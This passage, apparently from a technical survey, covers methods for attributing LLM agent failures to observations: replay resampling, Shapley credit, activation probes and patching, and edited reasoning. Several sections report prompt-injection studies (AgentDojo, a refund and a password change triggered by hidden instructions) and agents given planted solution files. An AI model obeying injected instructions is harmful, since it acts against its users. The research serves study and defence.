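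shift(k) = P(bad outcome | step k resampled) − 1

The 1 is the outcome of the recorded run, which failed. A shift of −0.6 means that the failure disappeared in 60% of the new runs.

A large shift doesn't prove that step k caused the failure. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund because of an instruction hidden in a message, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the lookup also makes the agent decide about the refund again, so the lookup can seem responsible even if it had nothing to do with the failure.

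Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose shift has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point at which deciding again could make the run succeed. In the refund example, that step is the decision to give a refund, because the agent has already committed to the refund by the time it calls the refund tool.

Mahale tested this rule on a simulated chain of four steps. The first and third steps are irrelevant, the second retrieves information, and the fourth is a tool call that usually follows the retrieval. In one example run, resampling the irrelevant first step shifted the average outcome by −0.50, the same as resampling the retrieval. Shah's rule chose the tool call in all 60 test runs, although resampling the tool call shifted the average outcome by only −0.05 in the example run.

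Mahale's alternative reuses the original random numbers in all later steps, so an irrelevant step always scores exactly zero. With this method, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's method finds which step made the difference. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant, because its direct and indirect effects can cancel out. This happened to the retrieval in about one run in ten, when the tool call did the opposite of what the retrieval indicated.

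Resampling is a poor way to measure dependence on observations because the observations stay the same. If the hidden instruction works every time, the agent will choose the refund in every resample and the analyst will find no responsible step, so the analyst has to change the message to test its influence. Mahale recommends checking how often resampling changes the action before interpreting a result of zero.

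### Dividing responsibility between steps

A failure may require errors at two steps, so that correcting either one prevents it. For example, a payment might go wrong only if the agent both misreads an invoice and skips a check. An analyst who tests the steps one at a time might hold each fully responsible and count the same failure twice.

Shah's software uses Shapley averaging to divide the responsibility. It holds some steps at their recorded actions, lets the agent choose the others again and estimates the chance of failure. If S is the set of steps held fixed, the value it divides is:

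v(S) = P(bad outcome | steps in S as recorded)

A run with 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of steps, so the software samples random orders of the steps instead of trying every set. It pairs each order with its reverse.

Shah tested this on a simulated failure that required mistakes at two of three steps. The total to divide was 0.91, which implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time when resampled (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps, close to the exact 0.455 each, and almost nothing to the third. With the same probabilities, resampling one step at a time gives shifts of 0.91 for the first mistake and 0.70 for the second, ignoring the sign. These add up to 1.61, well over the total of 0.91.

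The result shows that the estimator works on a simple problem with a known answer. Shah validated the software on only two such simulations, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. The estimator assigns credit to the agent's own steps, so an analyst who wants to divide credit between observations and internal state would instead have to replace those inputs in different combinations.

### CausalFlow and possible repairs

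*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's responsibility for a failed run by whether changing that step would have made the run succeed. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

This standard is easier to meet than Shah's. Resampling measures what the agent would probably have done on another try, whereas CausalFlow accepts any successful correction, including one the agent would almost never have chosen. A step can therefore score 1 without having caused the problem. If the stock tool wrongly returns 12 and the agent orders paper, replacing the order with a second stock check might repair the run. The order would then score 1, even though the agent followed its instruction and the faulty reading caused the mistake.

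The score also doesn't subtract the chance that the agent would have succeeded anyway. If an agent succeeds in 20% of unaltered replays and a correction makes no difference, the chance that at least one of three corrected runs succeeds is still about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by comparing with unaltered replays.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. The software can test a corrected program by running it, but on the two browsing benchmarks it counts a run as repaired when a language model predicts that the corrected run would have succeeded. An audit of 30 repairs from each of these benchmarks found that about nine in ten predicted successes were genuine. The model that proposed the corrections also received the correct answer as a reference. Withholding the answer lowered the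 repair rate by 21 percentage points on one browsing benchmark and 6 on the other.

### When a correct answer hides dependence

An observation can change what an agent does next without affecting the final result. Suppose the stock tool wrongly returns 80, so the agent postpones the order. Before finishing, it checks again, reads 12 and orders the paper. Anyone who looks only at whether it placed an order will miss that the false reading made it postpone.

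*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the ICML 2026 conference, tested how often agents recover in this way. The experimenters took successful HotpotQA runs by three models and, in each run, replaced one tool output that the agent had relied on, using six kinds of alteration. The agent then continued with tools that worked normally. This produced 3,175 altered runs.

The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%, depending on the test condition. In 54.8% of judged runs, or about 63% of the recoveries, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed fluent false statements.

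These results don't show that the altered outputs were unimportant. An agent may have ignored a false output, found the right fact in another search or already known the answer. These explanations imply different degrees of dependence, and we can't distinguish them from a correct final answer alone. The recovery rate might also be lower on harder tasks, since the test used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly.

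*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows how a task's success can hide a changed action. The experimenters froze runs just before a sensitive action and had one of three models choose that action again. They then replayed the remaining tool calls from the original run and checked whether the task succeeded. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task still passed even though the new action or its effect was wrong. The model had called the intended tool in 22 of those 23 cases, so a log of tool names would have looked normal in those 22.

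An analyst can reduce this problem by measuring several outcomes in the same replay, such as the stock agent's next tool call, the amount it ordered and the number of times it checked the shelf. If the false reading changed the next call but not the final order, that would show that the agent had used the reading and then recovered.

### Fixed histories and live interaction

Evaluators sometimes record what an agent would do at each step but keep the run on a fixed path regardless of the agent's choices. This takes fewer resources and makes comparisons easier, but the agent never encounters the results of its own choices.

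*MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with live interaction on four psychological tasks, including card games and a two-stage choice task called Castle. Testing two models with four memory settings and five starting conditions per task gave 160 matched pairs of runs. In the fixed-path runs, the environment carried out actions generated by a neural network trained on human behaviour and stored them in the agent's memory. In the live runs, the agent's own choices took effect.

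On the fixed path, the agents would have chosen a different action 43.1–53.0% of the time on average, depending on the memory setting. In Castle, the second-stage options differed between the fixed and live runs in 66.6% of rounds. In four of eight combinations of task and model, the choice of method also changed which memory setting produced the most human-like behaviour.

The disagreement rate would probably be lower if the fixed path came from an earlier run by the same agent. The confidence interval for the difference in memory's average benefit between the two methods also included zero, so the methods didn't clearly differ on that measure. The experiment does show that an agent's choices can substantially change what it later observes. Changing one observation on a fixed path measures its effect on each decision, but misses the observations that the altered decisions would have produced.

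### A proposed reporting standard

Published explanations of agent failures often come from people or language models reading completed transcripts. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading transcripts can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want claims about an agent's history to be supported by an experiment that changes the relevant part of the history and continues the run, or by an estimator validated against such experiments.

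An experimenter can correct an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length or insert a new error. Changing the source is especially relevant to distinguishing observations from internal state. In one experiment, models explicitly corrected an identical false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, tool or memory than when it came from their own earlier thoughts. An agent may therefore keep relying on its own summary of a false observation even if it would have questioned the original.

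Under the proposed standard, researchers would also report how closely a restored run matches a reference run when nothing has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this measurement a replay certificate. They illustrated the need for it with 24 saved states from a benchmark whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so a language model could not cause any differences. The table shows how many continuations differed from the live run when both started with the same random seed.

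| Method of restarting | 5% tool failure rate | 20% tool failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recorded steps from the beginning | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restore an identical snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restore the snapshot and the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots didn't record how many random numbers the live run had already used, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The final scores never differed either, because the program repeated failed calls until they succeeded.

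Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether such errors change the behaviour of a language-model agent, and they acknowledge that they didn't apply the full standard in either of their two measurements. Their evidence supports checking restored runs against a live one, but it doesn't show how often skipping that check has led to wrong published results.

Correcting a false observation in an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. If the agent deleted a file, the file is still missing, so the agent continues from a situation that the correct observation would not have produced. To measure the total effect, the analyst has to restart from before the deletion or correct both the history and the environment.

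### Cost, randomness and actions that cannot be undone

The number of replays needed grows quickly. In the stock example, the probability of an order falls from 0.90 to 0.05. Estimating this difference to within 10 percentage points takes about 53 replays with each reading. Testing 30 observations from one run to the same precision would take 3,180 partial runs.

Estimating the effect of a changed observation takes less compute than replaying the run, and can help an analyst choose which observations to replay. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to predict how shortening each tool's output will affect the later cost of a run. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the results of real replays, and it identified 82% of the tools that ranked among the three most important in each case. This is accurate enough to set priorities, but an analyst would still need replays to support a claim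 about a particular decision.

Using the same random numbers in altered and unaltered replays can reduce how many replays are needed. But once the contexts differ, the same random number may select different words. In Mahale's simulations, which used vocabularies of up to 100,000 words, the best possible method would select the same word from two distributions 82% of the time. Simply sharing the random number did so 63% of the time under the best conditions and 0.4% under the worst.

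Users of a commercial model usually can't control its random numbers, and the variation that remains at temperature zero can be large. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. The responses differed because of how the server grouped requests, and they became identical when the lab used software that removed this effect.

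Some environments can't be restored. An agent can't unsend an email, and a live web page may have changed since the original run. Analysts can build a simulated copy of the tools, but the result depends on how closely the copy matches the real tools. They can also reuse the recorded tool results, but only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 model calls in repeated runs had already diverged from the recorded run.

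Restoration can also fail without an error message. In another environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied back the saved database files, but the program kept using the version in its memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

If neither restoration nor a realistic simulation is possible, the analyst can still score single decisions as in the previous section, but this measures only direct effects.

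## Tracing the effect of an observation inside the model

A replay shows whether a changed observation leads to a different action, but not how the change reached the action. An analyst with access to the model's weights can examine the steps in between. A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly using the lists of earlier tokens. A tool result can affect a tool call only by changing these intermediate numbers, which are called activations.

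A probe tests whether an analyst can read a piece of information from the activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they change the agent's action. Information that a probe can read often has little effect on what the agent does.

### What a probe can read

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the paper-ordering agent's activations distinguish low stock from high stock. They run the agent on several hundred contexts with different readings and save its activations h at one layer, at the last token before it acts. They then fit a small classifier, usually a logistic regression:

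P(low | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w define a direction along which the activations for low and high readings differ. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. The analyst tests the probe on contexts that weren't used to fit it, often by calculating the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen low-stock context a higher score than a randomly chosen high-stock one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

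A perfect probe score would not show that the agent uses the reading. If the Monday agent ran on a language model, its activations might distinguish 12 from 80 even though the agent orders by the date. A probe fitted to the office records could also be detecting the date, since low stock occurs only on Mondays. Analysts therefore compare the probe with controls, such as a classifier that sees only the length and position of the text.

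Tools that describe activations in words have a similar limitation. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its interpretability tools usually produced descriptions of both a feature of the prompt and the agent's behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

### What activation patching tests

To patch the paper-ordering agent, the analyst first runs it with a reading of 80 and saves the activations. They then run it with a reading of 12, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. The remaining layers calculate as usual. If x is the probability of an order, the recovered fraction is:

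R = (x with patch − x at 12) / (x at 80 − x at 12)

Suppose the probability is 0.90 when the reading is 12, 0.05 when it is 80, and 0.39 with the patch. Then R = (0.39 − 0.90) / (0.05 − 0.90) = 0.60, so the patch produces 60% of the effect of changing the reading from 12 to 80.

Some patches are guaranteed to give an R of 1. Copying every position at one layer does so if the two contexts have the same length, because all later layers then match the run with 80. Copying only the last token's state at the top layer also does, because the next token depends only on that state. Narrower patches are more informative, but an R of zero at one position doesn't prove that the agent ignored the information. Another position may hold a copy, as with the alarm agent that had a stored copy of its alert.

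### A role signal that appears before it affects tool choice

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used both methods to trace how external text comes to affect tool choice. They first tested whether activations differ between an instruction and the same words supplied as data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" appeared both as a request to carry out and as a note to summarise.

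The probe could rely on quotation marks to identify the role, so the strictest test reversed the association between the two after the probe was fitted. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

They then patched Qwen's activations in 100 pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation. Qwen had to name the right tool. They replaced either the whole state at the last token before its choice, only the part along the role direction (the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data), or everything except that part.

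| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% flipped | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Probes could read the role at layers where patching the role direction changed none of the choices. This result supports the distinction between information that can be read from the model and information the model uses, but it doesn't prove that role drives the choice of tool. The weather and calculation prompts were both instructions, so they didn't differ in role. If swapping the component along the role direction changes the tool, that direction must also carry information about which tool the user wants. Yu and colleagues therefore claim only that the choice is sensitive to changes along this direction.

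Next, they edited activations in AgentDojo runs where a tool result contained hidden instructions. They estimated a new direction from the difference between runs in which the agent followed such instructions and runs in which it resisted them. They then reduced the activations along that direction at one layer of Qwen, in the same 96 runs each time.

| Position edited | Probe AUROC there | Attack success |
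|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% |
| The hidden instructions | 0.842 | 28.1% |
| A random token | 0.504 | 83.3% |

Position clearly mattered, although the two effective positions differed by only three runs. Depth also mattered, since moving the edit at the last token from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the attack success rate from 31.3% to 54.2%, and from 38.6% to 84.1% in runs with at least three steps. When the experimenters edited the entire tool output at layer 24, the rate was 32.3%. A likely explanation is that the text stays in the context, so later layers can draw on it again through positions the edit missed. Patching a single position in a long run may therefore underestimate an observation's influence.

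The original role direction also predicted whether attacks succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 24. But in a separate set of 240 chat-task runs, editing along this direction left the attack success rate near its usual 34.6%, while editing along a direction estimated from similar chat runs reduced it to 21.2%.

Even the effective directions worked mainly on the kind of source they were estimated from. A direction estimated from artificial tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly affected attacks through chat messages or stored memory.

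### Correct information that didn't lead to a fitting action

An agent can also act against facts it has in plain text. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* with a small file system in which an agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The first observation listed every lock. After some of the agent's commands, an announcement named a file whose lock had just switched, but didn't give its new setting. The agent could always work out which files were locked from the first list and the later announcements.

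The experimenters saved 400 decisions per model and changed the text that came just before the command. The table shows how many attempted moves and deletions targeted locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Correct table of current locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

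When given the correct table, both models could report almost perfectly which files were locked, but they still often chose to move a locked file. The proportion of unsafe attempts fell, but their number didn't clearly fall because the models attempted more moves.

Correct answers about locks also did not guarantee that the model would act safely. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 unsafe attempts on log files involved files that the history listed as locked, with no later event changing their status. Yet in the saved decisions, its answers about such unchanged locks were nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99.

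Patching suggested one reason. The experimenters compared pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file started locked. They copied activations from the locked history into the unlocked one and measured how this changed the command and the model's answer about the lock. Copying activations from the earlier history recovered up to 0.57 of the difference in the command for Qwen3-8B and 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B, but much less of the difference in the answer, which depended mostly on activations at the question's tokens. Asking an agent what it has observed therefore partly tests a different calculation from the one that selects its action.

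An action can also depend strongly on outdated information. In some pairs, the lock had switched since the start, but the model's answer and action both still followed the old setting. In these pairs, the earlier history recovered 0.81 of the difference in the action for Qwen3-8B and 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B. An auditor who saw only these high figures might conclude that the agent was responding well to its observations.

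The agent's notes sometimes made this worse. In 75 test cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a new announcement then meant that it was locked. Without reasoning, the model moved the file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when they were removed. Reasoning before the command reduced the number of moves with notes from 31 to 21. It also raised the model's score with notes from 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how far announcements moved actions in the right direction. The same observation can therefore have a much larger effect when the agent reasons before acting.

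### Beliefs and actions in strategic games

In games, an analyst can calculate how well an agent could have acted on the information it had. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who chose between them with fixed probabilities. The model could see the payoffs and all previous moves. The other games were a form of poker and a word game with a hidden role.

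The experimenters used probes to estimate hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, and called these estimates the model's "internal beliefs". In four of five tasks, the estimates were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. The model's written answers were therefore often a poor measure of the information in its activations.

Changing these beliefs had a limited effect. The experimenters pushed activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the model's choices moved toward those it made when the belief was true. The choices moved that way in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss's choices moved that way at close to the chance rate.

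In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal payoffs, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed about 98%.

The payoff result is weaker evidence of unused beliefs than it seems. The relevant belief, about the opponent's strategy, is close to a simple count of past moves, and a linear classifier given the raw game record performed nearly as well as the probe. The result therefore shows that the models made poor use of the observed moves, but they may never have worked out the opponent's strategy. Probes for harder facts, such as the opponent's type, did much better than classifiers given the raw record, but the payoff test didn't use those probes.

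The models played poorly partly because they preferred the option labeled A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference followed the letter A when the experimenters changed the order of the options. Sobotka and colleagues also tested newer closed models using their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its beliefs when it had two options, but the gap between its beliefs and actions reappeared with three.

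### Decoding which tool result feeds which call

Researchers can also use a probe to look for links between an agent's steps. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) recorded Qwen3-32B as it handled customer requests in a simulated online shop. They counted one tool call as feeding another if at least four consecutive characters of its output, such as part of a customer number, appeared in the later call's arguments.

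The probe identified these links with an AUROC of 0.869 across 1,129 pairs of calls. Calls tend to follow a typical order, and a classifier given only their positions reached 0.792. Adding tool names and overlapping text raised this to 0.830. The activations therefore added information, but much of the pattern was detectable without them.

The probe seemed to track the pattern of links more than the values passed along them. Replacing an identifier in a tool result had almost no effect on the decoded links, while replacing a whole result with an empty one changed them substantially. But only 32 of the 120 changed identifiers would have been used in a later call, so the identifier test could have missed a small effect.

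Patching an earlier call's activations slightly shifted the probe's reading at a later call, so the information traveled through the model. But the agent's next tool call didn't change in any of the tests, on either Qwen or Llama 3.3 70B. The decoded links therefore don't measure what determined the calls.

They can also miss important dependence. The paper-ordering agent reads 12 and then orders 10 reams. The 12 appears nowhere in the order, so this method finds no link, even though a reading of 80 would have prevented the order.

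### How much of the outcome is already fixed

Repeated sampling can show when an outcome becomes settled, without access to the activations. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed runs up to when an agent first read a tool result containing hidden instructions. They then continued each run several times and recorded whether the agent followed the instructions.

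Let p(s) be the probability of the outcome after a paused run s, and let ȳ be its average across the paused runs. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is ȳ(1 − ȳ). The share already fixed at the pause is:

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if each paused run always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if every paused run has the same chance of leading to the outcome.

Suppose an analyst pauses two paper-ordering runs just after the stock reading. In the first, the reading is 12 and the agent always orders. In the second, the reading is 19 but a delivery is due tomorrow, and the agent orders half the time. The average order rate is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between the two runs' order rates, 1 and 0.5, is 0.0625, so V is 0.0625 / 0.1875 = 0.33.

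The analyst can then stop the agent halfway through its reasoning and continue from there. In the second run, suppose half of the partly written reasoning texts lead to an order 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance between them is 0.16, out of the 0.25 that was still open in this run. The determined share D is therefore 0.64, and the share of the whole outcome now fixed is:

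V + (1 − V) × D = 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.64 = 0.76

Jia and colleagues applied this calculation to Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the model's reasoning mode on. When the agent read the text, 0.66 of the variance was already fixed. The share rose to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.84 after 50% and 0.87 after 70%. The later figures are approximate because they come from only 33 paused runs with uncertain outcomes and four continuations from each partial text.

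The share at reading time varied widely between models.

| Model and AgentDojo tasks | V without reasoning | V with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four groups | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and chat | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and chat | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confidence intervals for the change include zero for Qwen3-14B and Gemini. Reasoning also didn't reliably protect the agents. The attack success rate fell from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 6% to 51% for Nemotron and from 62% to 80% for Gemini.

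V shows when an outcome becomes fixed, but not which input fixed it. The paused runs can differ in the user's request and the agent's earlier steps as well as in the observation. For example, the Monday agent's decision is already completely settled when the stock reading arrives, so V is 1 even though the reading has no effect.

The method shows how reliable a single run is. For the Qwen, Nemotron and Llama models, two continuations from the same point agreed in 90–99% of cases without reasoning and 65–94% with it. For most task groups, identifying Qwen3-8B's more likely outcome with 90% confidence took 3 to 11 runs when the model reasoned.

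The partial reasoning didn't always show what the agent would do. In one banking run, the first half of the reasoning never mentioned a password, but the agent followed the hidden instructions and changed the password in the original run and all four continuations. Using probes on the activations didn't help predict the outcome earlier. During the first 20% of the reasoning, the probes did about as well as simple classifiers that used only the words.

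### Editing the reasoning while the evidence stays fixed

If the reasoning an agent writes helps to determine its action, changing that text should change the action even when every observation stays the same. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 study, applies this idea to how well an agent's answers rest on its evidence. The experiment keeps the evidence fixed and compares answers given after the original reasoning, after edited reasoning and without any visible reasoning. The effect of an edit can be written as:

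effect = P(supported | evidence, original reasoning) − P(supported | evidence, edited reasoning)

"Supported" means that the fixed evidence backs the final answer. In the stock example, the analyst would leave the tool result at 12 but change the agent's sentence "12 is below 20" to "12 is above 20". If the agent still ordered paper, the sentence would have had little influence on the decision. If it stopped ordering, it would have followed its own text rather than the tool result.

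Mouseli and Moayedi observed the second pattern in their file system. They gave the model one of two histories that differed only in whether a file was locked, along with the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it had the reasoning it had written for the locked history. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the observed lock altered whether the model moved the file in at most two cases. The observation therefore affected the decision almost entirely through the written reasoning.

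Changing only the statements about the lock altered the move in just one case, which suggests that the model followed the plan in the text more than the stated fact. When the lock had switched after the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

Robots controlled by models that write out their reasoning show similar variation. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), faulty instructions lowered a robot's task success, and correcting its reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss. Corrupting the reasoning under a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points. By contrast, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that another robot model, DeepThinkVLA, succeeded in 89% of tasks with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none, though a difference of up to about ten points could have gone undetected. The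 model's gripper commands differed from the original run for 19–27% of the edited texts, so the edits may have changed the robot's movements without changing whether the task succeeded.

How much written reasoning influences a model's answer can depend as much on the task as on the model. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) measured this influence by patching the activations of the written reasoning. The influence was close to zero for many factual questions but reached 0.56 on some logic problems.

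Written reasoning can also carry an observation's influence without mentioning the observation. *Thought Branches* (2025) resampled the reasoning of models that had received a hint but never mentioned it. The hint gradually changed what the models wrote, and its influence persisted in that text after the experimenters removed the hint.

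## How far current agents depend on what they observe

Experiments on language-model agents have found both too little and too much dependence on observations. Some agents ignored a complete solution to their task after finding it. Others followed misleading search results and did worse than they would have with no results.

### Solutions that agents found but didn't open

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use helpful information they weren't looking for. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems from GitHub) and AppWorld (everyday tasks, such as managing email, in simulated apps). In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a "solution" command and wrote in its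 help text that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

A solution counted as discovered when it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used when the agent issued a command that referred to it, even if that command only opened the file. Each agent attempted every task ten times.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent discovered the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
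|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models from 2025: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on terminal tasks. An agent has no reason to mention solution.sh when the file doesn't exist, so the noise floor for this test is close to zero. The use rate is therefore a fair estimate of the clue's effect on that one action.

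A folder listing shows a file's name but not its contents, so the agents were usually ignoring a sign that a solution existed, not the solution itself. A more explicit name didn't increase use of the file. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%. The planted solutions raised this model's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by less than three percentage points on the other two benchmarks.

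The agents did use other parts of the same outputs. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b read the help text, listed the available apps, including "solution", and then looked up the phone app its task required. Its next command therefore depended on one line of the help text, although the agent ignored another.

How often gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had discovered also varied with the task and settings. The table shows results from a single harness.

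| Benchmark | Tools | Reasoning effort | Discovered solutions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | Low | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | Medium | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | High | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command line | High | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command line and file editor | High | 11% |
| AppWorld | Command line | High | 0.5% |

On Terminal-Bench, prompting agents to investigate every discovered file raised the share of runs in which they used a discovered solution from 23% to 37%. The same prompt gave the best success rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues conclude that configurations that make agents more curious also make them more successful. But in all four of their comparisons, adding the file editor raised the success rate and lowered the use of discovered solutions, which doesn't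 fit this conclusion.

### Did the agents decline a shortcut?

An agent might leave solution.sh alone because it suspects a trap or thinks opening it would be cheating. It would then look inattentive even though it had considered the observation.

Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each discovery of the solution, to check whether the agents suspected a trap. GLM-4.7 found no such case. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in 0.2–4.9% of the runs in which they discovered the solution but didn't use it, depending on the model and benchmark. In 50–99.6% of these runs, they never mentioned the solution.

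These results make open refusal unlikely. An agent's silence is weaker evidence, because a model can be influenced by information it never mentions. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the runs where it discovered the solution but didn't use it, usually without explaining why it didn't. The classifier also had no separate category for agents that considered the file off limits.

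The researchers then told gpt-oss-120b to find and execute solution.sh in the Terminal-Bench runs. It used the file in 95% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks. The model was clearly able to use the solution, but the instruction also gave it permission, so this test can't distinguish whether it left the file unused in uninstructed runs out of inattention or reluctance.

In a more informative test, the researchers waited until the agent discovered the file, then asked it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The use rate rose from 37% to 53%. The message didn't tell the agent to use the file, so inattention probably explains a substantial part of the gap. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt had already told agents to investigate every file they found, so they are unlikely to have thought that opening one was forbidden. Planting a useful hint instead of a full answer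 would further test whether agents ignored the file to avoid cheating, because following a hint would not look like cheating.

### The copycat problem

Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn to overlook unexpected information during training. In the example runs used for fine-tuning, tool outputs normally fit the agent's plan. A model trained on such runs learns to look for particular facts and gets little practice changing its plan.

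The paper's fine-tuning experiments give this idea mixed support. Command A Reasoning used the planted AppWorld solution in 3.7% of runs after training on AppWorld's narrow range of tasks, and in 6.3% after training on broader terminal tasks. On SWE-Bench, however, it used the planted solution more often after training on similar software problems (21.5%) than after training on terminal tasks (14.8%). Three attempts to train models to use unexpected information did not raise the rate.

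Researchers had already described a related failure in imitation learning, where a program learns by predicting an expert's actions. Wen and colleagues called it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). An expert's action often resembles the previous one, so a program that sees past observations can predict well by inferring the expert's last action and repeating it.

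In recordings of human drivers, a car that is stationary in one frame is usually stationary in the next. A driving program can therefore match almost every frame by staying still whenever the car has been still, but it may then fail to move when the light turns green. As with the Monday agent, the mistake hardly shows in the recordings because the habit and the correct response usually coincide.

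*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang et al., 2022) discusses the finding that programs given a history of images sometimes perform worse than programs given only the latest one. The extra images make it easier to infer the previous action. This shows that training on successful examples can teach a program to rely on its past actions when it should respond to what it currently observes, though it doesn't prove that language-model agents ignore planted solutions for the same reason.

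### Reasoning that stops depending on the input

Reinforcement learning can produce another form of low dependence. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning remains varied but no longer depends on its input. For example, an agent that orders paper might keep rewording "I should assess the situation and choose the best action", whether the stock reading is 12 or 80.

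Developers often monitor training by measuring the entropy of the reasoning. If X is the agent's context and Z is its reasoning, the total entropy has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X)

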